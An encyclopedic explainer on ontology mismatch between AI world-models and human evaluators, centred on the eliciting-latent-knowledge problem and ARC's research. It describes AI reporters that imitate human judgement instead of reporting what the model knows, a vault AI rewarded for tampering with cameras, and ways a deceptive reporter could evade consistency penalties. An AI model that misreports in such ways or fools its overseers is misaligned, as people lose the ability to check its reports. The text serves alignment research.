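# Ontology mismatch between AI systems and human evaluators

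## What an ontology mismatch is

An ontology mismatch occurs when two parties represent the world in different categories, and the categories of one have no simple counterpart in the other. In AI safety, the two parties are usually an AI system and an evaluator, the person who judges the system's answers or behaviour. The evaluator may ask whether a diamond is still in a vault, whether a plan is safe, or whether people remain in control. The system may make very good predictions about the vault, the plan and the people using internal categories that include nothing much like "diamond", "safe" or "in control". It is then unclear what a "yes" from the system means or how anyone would check it.

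In philosophy, ontology is the study of what exists. In computer science, as *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) points out, an ontology is the way a particular system represents reality. It is the set of categories and variables in which a person or a model represents the world, and two competent parties can have different ones without either being wrong. According to *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), an Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative has compared methods for matching one ontology to another since 2004. Those ontologies are files with named classes, which a trained neural network doesn't come with.

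An ontology is part of a world-model, which is whatever a person or system uses to infer what is happening and to predict what it will observe. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, stresses that a world-model needs to reproduce only the aspects of the world required for useful prediction and control, not its full detail. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a real living room, and the world-model is the robot's position on a floor plan, which is enough for steering. The floor plan does not show whether the carpet is wool, which an owner might want to know.

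Observables are the things both parties can see or record, such as a frame of video. A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a world-model infers to explain the observables. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives Neptune as an example. Astronomers inferred the planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and it stayed latent for them until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846. Two parties can share every observable and still differ in how well they understand the latent variables. If a drone streams its camera and laser-ranging data to a person, the person sees the same clouds of points as the drone's AI but cannot interpret them, so the AI may have much better guesses about the shapes of nearby objects. Most of what evaluators care about, including safety, is latent.

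A translation maps states of one world-model to states of another that describe the same situation. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a simple example. A person has a single variable for where a diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". An AI instead has a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. The translation searches the points until it finds the diamond, then looks up which of the person's values covers that point. Christiano et al. concede that they have no precise account of what such functions should do in general, or even of why one should expect them to exist. Their intuition is that both world-models predict well because each somehow corresponds to reality, so a translation could go from the AI's model to reality and then to the person's model.

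### Eight objects on a table

An evaluator sorts eight objects by shape into four cubes and four balls. Two of each shape are red and two are blue. If a model sorts the objects by both shape and colour, its categories are red cube, blue cube, red ball and blue ball, and a function can map these to the evaluator's categories by ignoring colour. If the model sorts by colour alone, no function can map its categories to the evaluator's correctly. Its category "red" contains two cubes and two balls, so mapping "red" to either shape misclassifies two objects, and the same is true of "blue".

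If m(x) is the model's category for an object x and e(x) is the evaluator's, then a function f with f(m(x)) = e(x) for every object exists exactly when any two objects that share a model category also share an evaluator category. When this condition fails, the model's categories can still predict the evaluator's to some degree. If three of the four red objects were cubes and three of the four blue ones were balls, guessing shape from colour would be right for six of the eight objects. A map from categories to probabilities ("red" to "cube, 75%") would then give a partial translation.

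When the model sorts by shape and colour, its ontology is finer than the evaluator's, and its categories translate into the evaluator's with some loss of information. The standard example is an AI that represents atoms where people think of rigid bodies. Pärnpuu classifies such cases as changes of granularity. If the model instead treats all eight objects as "things on the table", its ontology is coarser, and the evaluator's categories map onto the model's but not the other way round. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that makes long-range predictions from principles about memes and sociology, without reference to what individual people want or believe. Such an AI should still predict well what individuals say, so it still has information about them, though its categories don't capture it.

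Colour and shape are cross-cutting categories. Sorting by one does not refine a sorting by the other, so translation fails in both directions. The same is often true of social categories. Pärnpuu mentions the pointing finger, which is neutral in one culture and a serious insult in another. A system that sorted gestures by their physical form could not map its categories to "insult" unless it also represented where the gesture took place.

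One side can also lack a category altogether. Suppose some of the eight objects contain iron and there is a magnet under the table. The model has a category for magnetic things and the evaluator has none. By the test above, the model may only be sorting more finely, since it can still track shape. But the evaluator, who could attend to colour if it mattered, has no concept with which to ask why some cubes slide and others don't. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) give a formal account of a related case, in which an unobserved concept induces relationships between known concepts that the existing ontology cannot make consistent. They detected such frustration in the internal representations of large general-purpose networks, on real language and vision tasks, and found that adding the missing concept to an interpretable model brought its representations closer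 to the machine's.

An AI may also lack a concept that humans use. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI whose world-model has viruses, working with people who explain influenza by miasma, or bad air. If ten guests fall ill after a party, Christiano and colleagues would like the AI to say that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern of illness that people attribute to miasma. If someone poisoned the guests, they would like it to say there was no miasma. They do not insist on these answers, because the theory of miasma has too little detail to make the right answer unambiguous, and they regard settling it as a job for philosophy more than for machine learning.

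They worry most about a different kind, a "messy" mismatch, which nobody could describe cleanly in terms of higher or lower levels, and in which a person might not recognise the machine's categories as abstractions at all. They tentatively suggest that the machine might have rules of thumb about how to think that are tangled up with beliefs about objects, or that it might reason over a mass of correlations that captures real regularities without any hierarchy. In the table example, a model with no settled sorting might group a red ball with a blue cube when it predicts shadows, regroup them when it predicts what will roll, and mix in the position of the lamp both times. A function from its internal states to "cube" and "ball" could still exist, as a list with one entry per state. Anyone could read that list for eight objects, but nobody could read it for a large network, which is why the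 definition of a mismatch refers to a *simple* counterpart. Li and colleagues restrict the permitted functions for a similar reason. If the function is complicated enough, finding a "world-model" in a network shows little about the network itself.

It is hard to judge from the 2021 report alone how seriously to take the messy case. Its main evidence is that researchers could recognise some structures and computations in the language models of the time but could not understand many others. Christiano and colleagues accept that these models might mostly use human concepts that nobody had yet found. They also think a deep mismatch about physics is unlikely, and would be relatively easy to translate if it did occur. The fear therefore rested largely on how little anyone knew about the inside of networks, so later evidence is directly relevant to it.

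### Errors, lies and words

Suppose the evaluator points at a ball and the system answers "cube". This can happen without an ontology mismatch. The system may sort objects by shape exactly as the evaluator does but have misjudged this one in poor light, which is a factual error because it assigned the wrong value to the right variable. Or it may represent the object internally as a ball but still answer "cube", which people ordinarily call lying. Or it may use "cube" as its word for balls, in which case the categories match one to one and a two-line dictionary is enough to translate between them.

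Friedl and colleagues distinguish precisely between error and lying. An answer about a variable is truthful if it gives the variable's actual value, and honest if it gives the value that the system's own world-model makes most probable, given what the system observes. A system that cannot tell its wind gauge is jammed could honestly report a calm day during a gale. Both definitions require the question to name a variable, and Friedl and colleagues explicitly assume that the true model of the environment and the system's own model contain the same variables. This assumption sets mismatch aside, but they ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that maps to nothing in one's world-model. A system that sorted objects only by colour would be in that position when asked about shape. It would have no belief about shape to report or hide, yet training could still teach it to answer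 "cube" confidently.

### From an agent's goals to an evaluator's questions

The problem first came up in AI safety as a question about goals. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), de Blanc observed that an agent's goal may refer to the states of its world-model or to the objects in it. If the agent then replaces the model with a better one, the goal may no longer be well defined. De Blanc's example is an agent taught classical physics whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, specified through the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, which may contain no reference to atoms, it has no obvious way to score any state. De Blanc rejected defining the goal over the agent's sensory inputs, which do not change with the model, because builders care about the world and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate.

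The proposed repair was a map between two finite models, the old model O₀ and the new model O₁. Each has a finite set of hidden states, a table T of the probabilities of moving from state to state under each action x, and a table A of the probabilities of each sensor reading in each state. The goal is a utility function U, which assigns a number to every state of O₀. De Blanc looked for a stochastic map φ from O₁ to O₀, which gives each new state a probability distribution over old states. Composing U with φ then gives every new state a score. A second map, from O₀ to O₁, is written φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse.

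To choose the maps, de Blanc asked that each model be able to simulate the other, a condition computer scientists call bisimulation. Start in a state of the new model, translate it into the old, predict there what action x will do, and translate the result back. The outcome should match the new model's own prediction. The sensor readings should agree as well. De Blanc measured disagreement with the Kullback-Leibler divergence D, which is zero when two probability distributions coincide and grows as one becomes a worse approximation of the other. The maps to choose are those that minimise

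Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

(The formula as printed in the paper has an extra factor in the two sensor terms, which the sizes of the tables rule out; this version follows de Blanc's description in words.)

In the test case, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. Its model of the corridor has four cells, but it discovers that there are five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. A simple search, run ten times, found several candidate mappings from the new model to the old one. The best mapped each end to the matching end, the second cell to the second and the fourth to the third, and split the middle cell almost evenly between the old model's two middle cells. The right-hand end kept a utility of 1 and every other cell got 0, which matches common sense. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and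 said it was intractable for large ontologies.

It has a deeper weakness, which Christiano and colleagues noted ten years later. Suppose the diamond is gone, but someone has tampered with the sensors so that it looks safe to a person. A map built to reproduce the person's predictions does best by translating this state into one in which the diamond is safe, which matches what the person would observe but is wrong about the diamond.

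*Ontology identification problem*, a page on Arbital, a website founded by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates the problem with an agent built to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal seems precise, since diamond can be measured by counting the carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not nuclei, and the agent can consider only hypotheses in which the universe is made of indivisible atoms and carbon is object type 6. When the agent finds evidence of nuclear physics, it cannot conclude, as a person would, that carbon atoms had six protons all along, because none of its hypotheses contains a proton. Its best remaining explanation is that a universe of classical atoms contains an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. The agent then tries to maximise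 diamond in that imaginary outer universe, and we cannot predict what it would do in the real one.

The example combines two kinds of ignorance that Arbital separates. Programmers may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, or they may know and still be unable to find diamonds in the agent's internal representation. The second problem is likely to arise first, because a system can find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers new physics. Even a good translation leaves decisions open. Once the agent's model of the world includes neutrons, the agent has to decide whether carbon-14, which bonds like ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, counts as carbon. Arbital compares this to deciding how much people should care about chimpanzees, which more facts about brains would not settle by themselves.

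One reader objected in a comment on the page that the difficulty arises only because the toy example has a goal written by hand into a fixed ontology, which nobody would do in a serious system. The reader argued that an agent that had learned from experience what a word refers to could use the same mechanism again after its model of physics changed. This objection gives a reason to doubt that real systems would fail as the diamond-maker does, but it leaves open whether the learned mechanism would pick out the right thing. The 2021 report took up that question.

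Christiano and colleagues recast the problem as one of answering questions. In their scenario, developers don't write an ontology by hand. They train a predictor, which predicts the world, and then train a reporter to answer questions from the predictor's internal state. The goal is for the reporter to be a direct translator, which maps the predictor's conclusions into human categories. The worry is that it will instead be a human simulator, which gives the answer a person would reach from the observations. Christiano and colleagues also narrowed the target to questions whose answer would be unambiguous to anyone who understood what had happened. This excludes the carbon-14 case but includes whether a chair is the one you sat on a minute ago. An AI that represents only shifting physical fields should still answer that it is the same chair, unless someone has swapped it for a lookalike. Christiano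 and colleagues were unsure how much of the remaining difficulty lay in matching ontologies, and considered 50% and 5% equally plausible.

Researchers now have two tools for looking directly for categories inside a network. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a labelled property, such as "the object is a ball", from the network's internal activity. Because researchers start with the evaluator's category, they can only find what somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to represent the first network's activity using a few active features from a large dictionary. These features are derived from the network's activity rather than from the evaluator's categories, so people then have to work out what, if anything, each one means.

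Opinions differ on how far an AI system's concepts can be translated into human ones. Some researchers hold that a correct translation exists but that training may miss it. Others expect different minds that predict the same world to converge on the same concepts, which would make most mismatches shallow. Some philosophers argue that the evidence always allows more than one translation, and there is a related dispute about whether a conceptual scheme, meaning a system of concepts that organises experience, could be untranslatable at all. Another proposal is for people to learn the machine's concepts. Part of the disagreement is empirical and concerns whether separately trained networks share one set of internal concepts and whether they sort things as people do. The rest is about what a system can learn from human feedback when nobody knows which categories the evaluator had in mind, and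 whether people can check a system's reported beliefs when its categories differ from their own.

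## The view that a translation exists but training may miss it

Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center expected that a correct translation from an AI's world-model into human categories usually exists. They worried that training would not find it, because a reporter that merely imitates people's judgements can score just as well.

### The guarded diamond

In their scenario, a building called the SmartVault protects a diamond with more sensors and actuators than any person could operate, so an AI operates them. The AI's core is a predictor, which takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions and outputs a prediction of what the camera will show next. A search procedure tries many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Many sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the video. A sequence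 that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera can also produce a video that looks good, and the search does not penalize it.

The predictor can forecast that video correctly only if its internal state somehow reflects the tampering. The developers therefore attach a reporter and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, because they would often give it the wrong answer in situations they don't understand. They hope that the reporter will also answer correctly in harder cases.

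To see how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a diagram with arrows from each variable to those that depend on it, together with the probability of each variable's values given the variables that point to it. The predictor fixes the first part of the video and the actions, computes how probable each combination of the other variables is, and uses this to forecast the rest of the video. They suppose that people also use a Bayes net, with different variables, to infer what happened from the whole video. Christiano and colleagues don't think real networks or real people are this tidy, but they think a good training method shouldn't fail just because a predictor reasons this way.

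Here, a direct translator converts values in the predictor's net into values in the human net, while a human simulator fills in the human net as a person would from the actions and the video alone.

| What happens | What people infer from the video | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
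| A thief takes it behind a clumsy fake image | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it behind a flawless fake image | Safe | Gone | Safe |

People can label the first three cases correctly, and the two reporters agree on them. The reporters differ only in the last case, which people would label wrongly. If such a case got into the training data, its label would favour the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling errors aside because they see many ways to reduce or tolerate them. Even without such errors, the training data would fit both reporters equally well.

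### Two maps between world-models

Christiano has also stated the problem formally. Let S be the set of possible histories of the world in a person's categories, and P the person's probabilities for them. Let Ω be the set of possible observations, and let O map each history to what one would observe in it. The AI has its own histories S′, probabilities P′ and observation function O′, but the same Ω, since both parties see the same video. The function Answer takes a question q and a probability distribution over S and returns a reply in ordinary language.

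The intended map c, from S′ to S, is the correct translation. After an observation ω, a reporter that uses it gives

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω))).

It works out in the AI's terms what probably happened, translates the result and then answers. A reporter that imitates a person gives

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)).

The map c does not appear in this formula. The reporter in effect uses an indirect map, which goes through the observations:

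c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′)).

The map c* takes one of the AI's histories, works out what the camera would show, and returns what a person would believe on seeing it. Suppose people think a diamond shown on camera is 99.9% likely to be there. The AI's model contains one history in which the diamond is there and another in which it is missing but a hacked camera still shows it. The map c sends these to two different human histories, but c* sends both to the same distribution, with a 99.9% chance that the diamond is there, because the camera shows the same thing in both.

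Writing down HumanAnswer takes only the human world-model, P and O, while IntendedAnswer also takes c, which may be long and complicated. If c is longer than the whole human world-model, any training method that favours short programs will favour imitation. Christiano thought this plausible but was not very confident in it, and considered that c might be simple.

### Better labels, and a network without diamonds

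One remedy is to collect labels that a person watching the video couldn't have produced. Someone could operate the vault, try to fool other people and then record what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could discover. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, sees no sign of them and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the case wrong, and training will penalise it. A reporter that imitates an ideally thorough observer, who checks all hundred flaws, gets it right, though it would still miss an attack that relied on physics nobody knows.

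AI assistants could then help people learn the missing physics. But gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, may acquire some knowledge with far fewer resources than people and their assistants would need to learn it by doing science. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold could cost much less to train than one that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. Christiano and colleagues want a method that adds little to the cost of training, so that developers have no economic reason to do without it.

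The most ambitious proposal, imitative generalisation, is to give people the predictor's knowledge directly. It searches for the change to the human Bayes net that would most help people predict the videos, and people then use the improved net to label difficult cases. This would work if the search added variables for transistors, say, and left "diamond" and "robber" alone. But the search mainly rewards prediction, and good prediction may not require a variable for diamonds. If the best net has none, people who adopt it can forecast the video but cannot tell from it whether the diamond is in the room, because they know of no link between its variables and their own. The result could be worse if the net kept a variable labelled "diamond" but changed its meaning, because people might not notice.

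Christiano and colleagues do not think this is hopeless. They imagine aliens giving us the program that simulates our universe and a display that shows us walking around in it. Discovering the program's rules by ordinary science might take tens of thousands of years, but finding which parts of the running program correspond to us might take only a few, and the right match might be obvious once found. However, they could not describe how people would recognise the right match for an arbitrary neural network, which a training method would need.

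### Five penalties

If two reporters fit every label, developers can still choose between them based on something other than their answers. Training then minimises the error on the labels plus λR, where R measures some undesirable feature of the reporter and λ sets its weight. Both reporters have zero error, so training favours the one with the lower R. Christiano and colleagues considered five such features.

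A penalty on complexity should favour a direct translator over a human simulator only while the translator is shorter. The simulator has to contain the whole human world-model, so its length depends only on that model. The translator needs only a definition of each human category in the predictor's terms, but it grows with the distance between the predictor's categories and ours. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the simulator takes 12,000 bits and the translator takes 1,000 bits plus 3,000 for each layer of abstraction it has to cross. The translator is shorter with three layers, at 10,000 bits, but longer with four, at 13,000. Developers could train a separate reporter for each question, which shortens the translator but not the simulator, because even one answer requires the whole human model. If a translator for one question takes 200 bits plus 600 per layer, it is shorter than the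 simulator up to the nineteenth layer and longer from the twentieth.

The counterexample therefore needs many layers, or layers that each add a lot to the translation's length. Christiano and colleagues illustrate it with a sequence that runs from rigid bodies through molecules and atoms to fields. They admit that this isn't very realistic and that the sequence can't go on for ever, since the physical world has finite complexity. They suspect that other mismatches could lengthen a translation in the same way. They also built a cleaner case in the Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die by fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell, while people see only how many cells are alive in each large block and think in terms of objects that sit still, flicker or drift diagonally. The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for each object, so its length grows in proportion to the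 size of the pattern. The simulator stores only how the objects behave, so its length grows more slowly. Whether real networks resemble this is an empirical question. If "diamond" is a short function of a network's internal state, the counterexample does not apply to that network.

Penalising computation time looks more promising. To answer a question, a simulator has to reason through the human net, while a translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached. But if the predictor has ten trillion variables, a translator might have to consult a great many of them for each answer, and the time this takes grows with the size of the predictor. The simulator's time need not grow if the inferences that come up in training are fairly easy for it. Some inferences are practically impossible, such as recovering a message from good encryption, but neither reporter could make those. Christiano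 and colleagues found this counterexample more hopeful than the earlier ones, because somebody might devise training cases in which translation is the fastest way to answer.

The order of the predictor's computation offers another way to tell the reporters apart. The predictor computes the theft before the final images. A translator can answer once the theft has been computed, but a simulator needs the whole video, because the thief's fake screen might rip later and reveal the theft. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter for reading late variables, meaning those that the predictor needs a lot of computation to reach. The counterexample is a very careful thief who first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and then steals the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe that the diamond is safe, although the thief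 may or may not take it. A reporter that says "safe" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so can therefore answer earlier than an honest reporter.

A translator also works with only one predictor. It might detect the diamond by checking whether variables 38 and 187 are equal, which would produce nonsense with a predictor that has different variables. A simulator reads only the video, so it works with many predictors. Penalizing a reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with should therefore count against simulators. But a simulator can avoid the penalty by checking a few details of the predictor and giving nonsense answers if they are not as expected. This requires a stored description of the predictor, which can be short if the predictor is enormous but follows simple rules, like a simulation of countless atoms that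 all obey the same few laws. Christiano and colleagues concede that such a predictor would also need a detailed account of how the atoms are arranged at the start, including those in people's brains. They doubt that this is enough to make the penalty work, but they consider the question open.

Finally, developers can compare a reporter's answers across many inputs. Suppose the vault's actions sometimes include repeated access to one location in memory, which looks harmless but helps to corrupt the camera. In those cases the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to the vault really stopping the thief, so the diamond appears safe about half the time. People notice the memory access but attach no importance to it, and they assign each event a 1% chance. When the diamond appears safe, they therefore consider the two explanations equally likely. A human simulator reports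 tampering in about 25% of these cases, a successful defence in about 25%, and both together almost never, although independent events with those frequencies would coincide about 6% of the time. A direct translator reports tampering in about 49% of cases and a successful defence in about 1%, and the two coincide as often as chance predicts. Developers can penalise a reporter whose answers coincide less often than chance predicts, because this suggests that it is inferring what happened from the video.

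A more elaborate simulator could look for such patterns and adjust its answers to remove them. It would have to find where people's predictions go wrong, which takes a lot of computation if it has to run the full predictor. A smaller model might be enough. If the human net has size N, the smaller model 2N and the predictor a trillion times N, consulting the smaller model many times still takes much less computation than translating. Christiano and colleagues suspected that some way to cheat always exists, since otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth, and there is a logical argument that statements can easily be true under some interpretation. But they called their reasoning on this point "very far from watertight".

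### How much the counterexamples establish

Most of these counterexamples depend on a predictor so large or so alien that translation is harder than imitation. They aren't evidence that real predictors are like that. Christiano and colleagues describe their research as a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker looks for any coherent situation in which it fails. They chose this standard because they fear that a method that works for human-level AI could break down soon afterwards, leaving little time to find another. But because one conceivable failure is enough to reject a method, we can't infer much from the rejected methods about how often training would go wrong in practice. Experiments on reading beliefs from models provide more direct evidence.

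Christiano and colleagues conceded that it was plausible that the simplest approach, training on easy questions and hoping for the best, would produce an honest reporter. They also thought that a deep mismatch about physics was unlikely, and that people doing science would be unusually well placed to deal with one because they could track how the new physics gives rise to familiar objects. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. If the group had to act at once, they would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and treat a plan as suspect if any reporter reported tampering. This requires only one honest reporter, provided that the others don't keep raising false alarms. They expected this approach to fail for large models that run their own learning or planning internally.

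In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). According to its *ELK prize results*, the Center received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to get around every counterexample the Center had listed so far. The Center then described a further counterexample to each of the main families of proposals.

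One prize-winning idea was to require that a reporter's answers change smoothly. In a hypothetical series of thefts, a thief raises a screen showing a film of the diamond, taking half as long on each attempt. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames of video. The world is almost the same as on the ninth attempt, and a translator's answers hardly change, but a simulator switches from "gone" to "safe". The requirement is difficult to apply because a small change in the world must be defined using only the predictor's internal state. If the predictor stores its conclusions as sentences, inserting the word "not" changes its state only slightly but greatly changes what the sentence describes.

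Another idea was to train a series of predictors, each slightly more capable than the last and with its own reporter, and to penalise only the change from one reporter to the next. The first reporter would probably be honest, and staying honest might always require a smaller change than switching to imitation. This fails if a predictor starts to use a second, different way of predicting. Even if that method has little influence at first, an honest reporter needs a new translation for it, and imitating people may require a smaller change. The reporter would then answer honestly from some of the predictor's knowledge and imitate people for the rest.

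The Alignment Research Center had already considered most of the approaches it received, and was surprised by how similar the proposals were. The similarity could mean that few simple ideas remain, or it could be because everyone was responding to the same report.

### Events that nobody can understand

Even if training finds the direct translator, the map c still discards anything that has no place in human categories. Christiano considered an AI whose plan involves building tiny machines that could easily overpower people. If people have no concept of such machines, the translation shows a world in which people are in control, so even an honest reporter wrongly says that they are.

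Christiano at first expected this to be a severe problem, but came to the tentative view that events we can't understand matter only if they have consequences we can understand. If the machines kill people, cut off their food or shut them out of decisions, a direct translator can report it in ordinary words. People can do without an explanation of how the machines work as long as the AI keeps them safe and preserves their options while they learn more. In time they would learn about the machines and could decide what to do about them.

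The argument is weakest when something interferes with the learning itself. Christiano and colleagues imagine a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants the world to make paperclips. Five years later, a viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful, and nothing along the way looked wrong. Their remedy is to compare the future selves that would result from many possible advertisements, which can be done without understanding the trick. Beforehand, the viewer had no strong preference about which advertisement to watch. If almost all the future selves think little of paperclips and one is devoted to them, the AI should not act on that one's opinion.

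Christiano and colleagues point out that their remedy can backfire. If people reasoned well only in air of roughly the normal composition and slowly went mad in anything else, then across all possible atmospheres most future selves would be mad, and the sane one would be the exception. Christiano and colleagues would therefore add a presumption in favour of conditions like those to which people are adapted. The AI would then have to judge which new conditions are most like the old ones, which again depends on the categories it uses to compare them.

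Timing is a further difficulty. If machines do nothing for twenty years and then act within an hour, anyone could understand the consequences, but only once it is too late. The principle therefore has to cover predicted consequences, and the predictor has to look far enough ahead. Christiano replied that an AI or an adversary that uses such machines to cause harm must itself reason about their long-term effects, so people need an AI that can reason equally well on their behalf. This reply is reasonable for deliberate attacks. For a slow side effect that nobody intended, there may be no such reasoning to match, but then the AI could be as ignorant as everyone else, and the mismatch would not be the cause.

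The principle also protects people's own safety better than it protects everything they might come to value. Christiano and colleagues mention that judging whether an alien form of life has moral value might require concepts we lack. An AI could destroy such life before people had learned those concepts, and they would understand the loss only afterwards. Preserving options guards against this only if the AI recognises that there is something to preserve. The whole argument presupposes a direct translator, because a human simulator would not report even obvious consequences if someone had corrupted the sensors.

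### What an automatic method would imply

A group of alignment researchers asked what would follow if somebody solved the problem. They assumed a method that starts from a limited set of cases that people can label perfectly and produces a reporter with two properties. The reporter never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", though it may answer "no" too often. It also answers "yes" in at least one case outside the set. People would want the first property before approving a plan they can't follow. Without the second, the reporter would be useless because it would never answer "yes" outside the set.

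Developers can repeat such a method. Every new "yes" is correct, so they can add those cases to the training set, train another predictor and reporter, and collect more. If they can always find a predictor whose internal workings contain what the next step needs, the process can continue as long as any case remains uncovered. The researchers did not prove that it would eventually cover every case, since with infinitely many cases each round might add less than the one before. If it did, a modest number of labelled videos would yield a reporter that was right about diamonds in every possible situation.

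They found this hard to believe, because extending a concept to unfamiliar situations often depends on what people want from it. Their example was a robot surgeon that turns a dog into its own mirror image. The dog looks healthy, but it will starve because its body can't use any food on Earth. Nobody would mind if the same thing happened to a diamond. To handle both cases correctly, a reporter would need information about why mirroring matters for dogs and not for diamonds, but its training data contained only answers to factual questions. It could decline to answer in strange cases, but identifying which strange cases matter seems to require the same information. The researchers concluded informally that no automatic method could provide both guarantees from a limited set of examples. People might still work out a network's categories piece by piece.

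Readers replied that the argument shifts from questions that have an objective answer in every case to cases where the question's meaning is in doubt, which Christiano and colleagues had deliberately excluded. A reporter could answer "ambiguous" in such cases, and an AI choosing between plans could keep to futures in which the diamond is clearly safe. Another reply was that anyone who assumes a true answer for every case has already assumed the information about values, so there is no mystery about where that information came from.

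These replies are strong. The argument also assumes that a suitable predictor can always be found, however large the set of cases has grown, which is a much bigger assumption than generalising once. It depends heavily on the guarantee being perfect, too. If each round had a 1% chance of letting in a false "yes", a hundred rounds would all be free of error only about 37% of the time. The researchers suspected that a weaker guarantee would lead to the same conclusion, but they did not show how to stop errors from accumulating.

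The dog example still poses a problem. The question "Will the dog be alive in a month?" has a clear answer, which a direct translator could give. But an owner who has never heard of mirror-image molecules has no particular reason to ask it, and may ask only "Is the dog healthy?"

### From translation to explanation

By November 2022 the Alignment Research Center had turned to a method that doesn't require anyone to locate the diamond in the network. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* starts from a set of trusted cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it is there. Researchers look for an explanation, in terms of the network's weights, of why the predictor forecasts a diamond in those cases, then check whether the same explanation applies to a new case. If the camera normally shows a diamond because light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms, a fake installed between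 two frames needs a different explanation, however good it looks.

The proposal includes a small test in the Game of Life. Two sensors report whether single cells are alive. In training, whenever the second sensor fires exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider (a small pattern that travels diagonally) has passed from one to the other. In a new case, two separate gliders hit the sensors with the same timing. The method has to detect that the cause is different even though the readings are the same. It would presumably also flag harmless new causes, so people would still have to investigate each alarm.

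The Alignment Research Center acknowledged that it had no adequate definition of an explanation, and that finding explanations might prove impossible. According to *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), which concerns language models, these techniques may work for low-stakes uses, but high-stakes uses probably require better detection and better ways to evaluate it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal overview by one of the center's researchers that was online by May 2026, says that nobody has turned the hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that the work is "mostly on the back burner".

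The Alignment Research Center now works mainly on what it calls the matching sampling principle. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, describes this as a shift away from the earlier agenda, which the visitor found philosophically sensible but hard to turn into experiments on current models. Researchers usually estimate a network's average behavior by running it on many sample inputs. This assumes that untested inputs would give similar results, which is dangerous if the network behaves badly only in rare situations. The principle holds that, for any type of network, some method can estimate such averages from the weights and, across random networks of that type, do at least as well as sampling. The Center has an algorithm that beats sampling for simple layered networks with random weights, and it has opened a public contest to improve on its methods.

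Trained networks are harder because their weights have structure that random weights lack, and an estimate has to account for it. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critique by a former researcher at the Center, questions whether anyone can find the explanations this requires. The discussion there also includes a case for optimism, which compares the search for explanations to ordinary training. One might equally have doubted that training could discover when to replace "apples fall down" and "pears fall down" with a general theory. In *Returning to ARC*, the Center's incoming executive director calls the search for explanations an ambitious bet and plans to spend six months driving it forward.

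If the estimates worked, developers could calculate how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe and train it until that probability was acceptably small. They would first need a function that scores a model's outputs, or states of the world, as good or bad. The Alignment Research Center overview calls this the most neglected part of the agenda. A function that scores states of the world has to identify people and harm in the terms used to describe those states. If those terms are a model's unfamiliar categories, the function would need much of the translation that the 2021 report set out to find.

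## The view that different minds converge on the same concepts

Christiano and colleagues expected a translation between world-models to exist but could not say why. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed a reason, called the natural abstraction hypothesis. It holds that the world itself favours certain concepts, and that very different minds that learn to predict the world end up with roughly the same ones. If the hypothesis is true, a capable AI will usually have something close to "diamond" among its internal categories.

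Wentworth's *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* describes abstraction as summarising whatever information in one part of the world is relevant far away. A mouse fleeing from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is running, but not how each hair moves, because noise drowns out the effect of a single hair before it could matter to the mouse. A dog chasing the same cat needs much the same summary. According to the hypothesis, most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and a wide range of minds converge on approximately the same ones.

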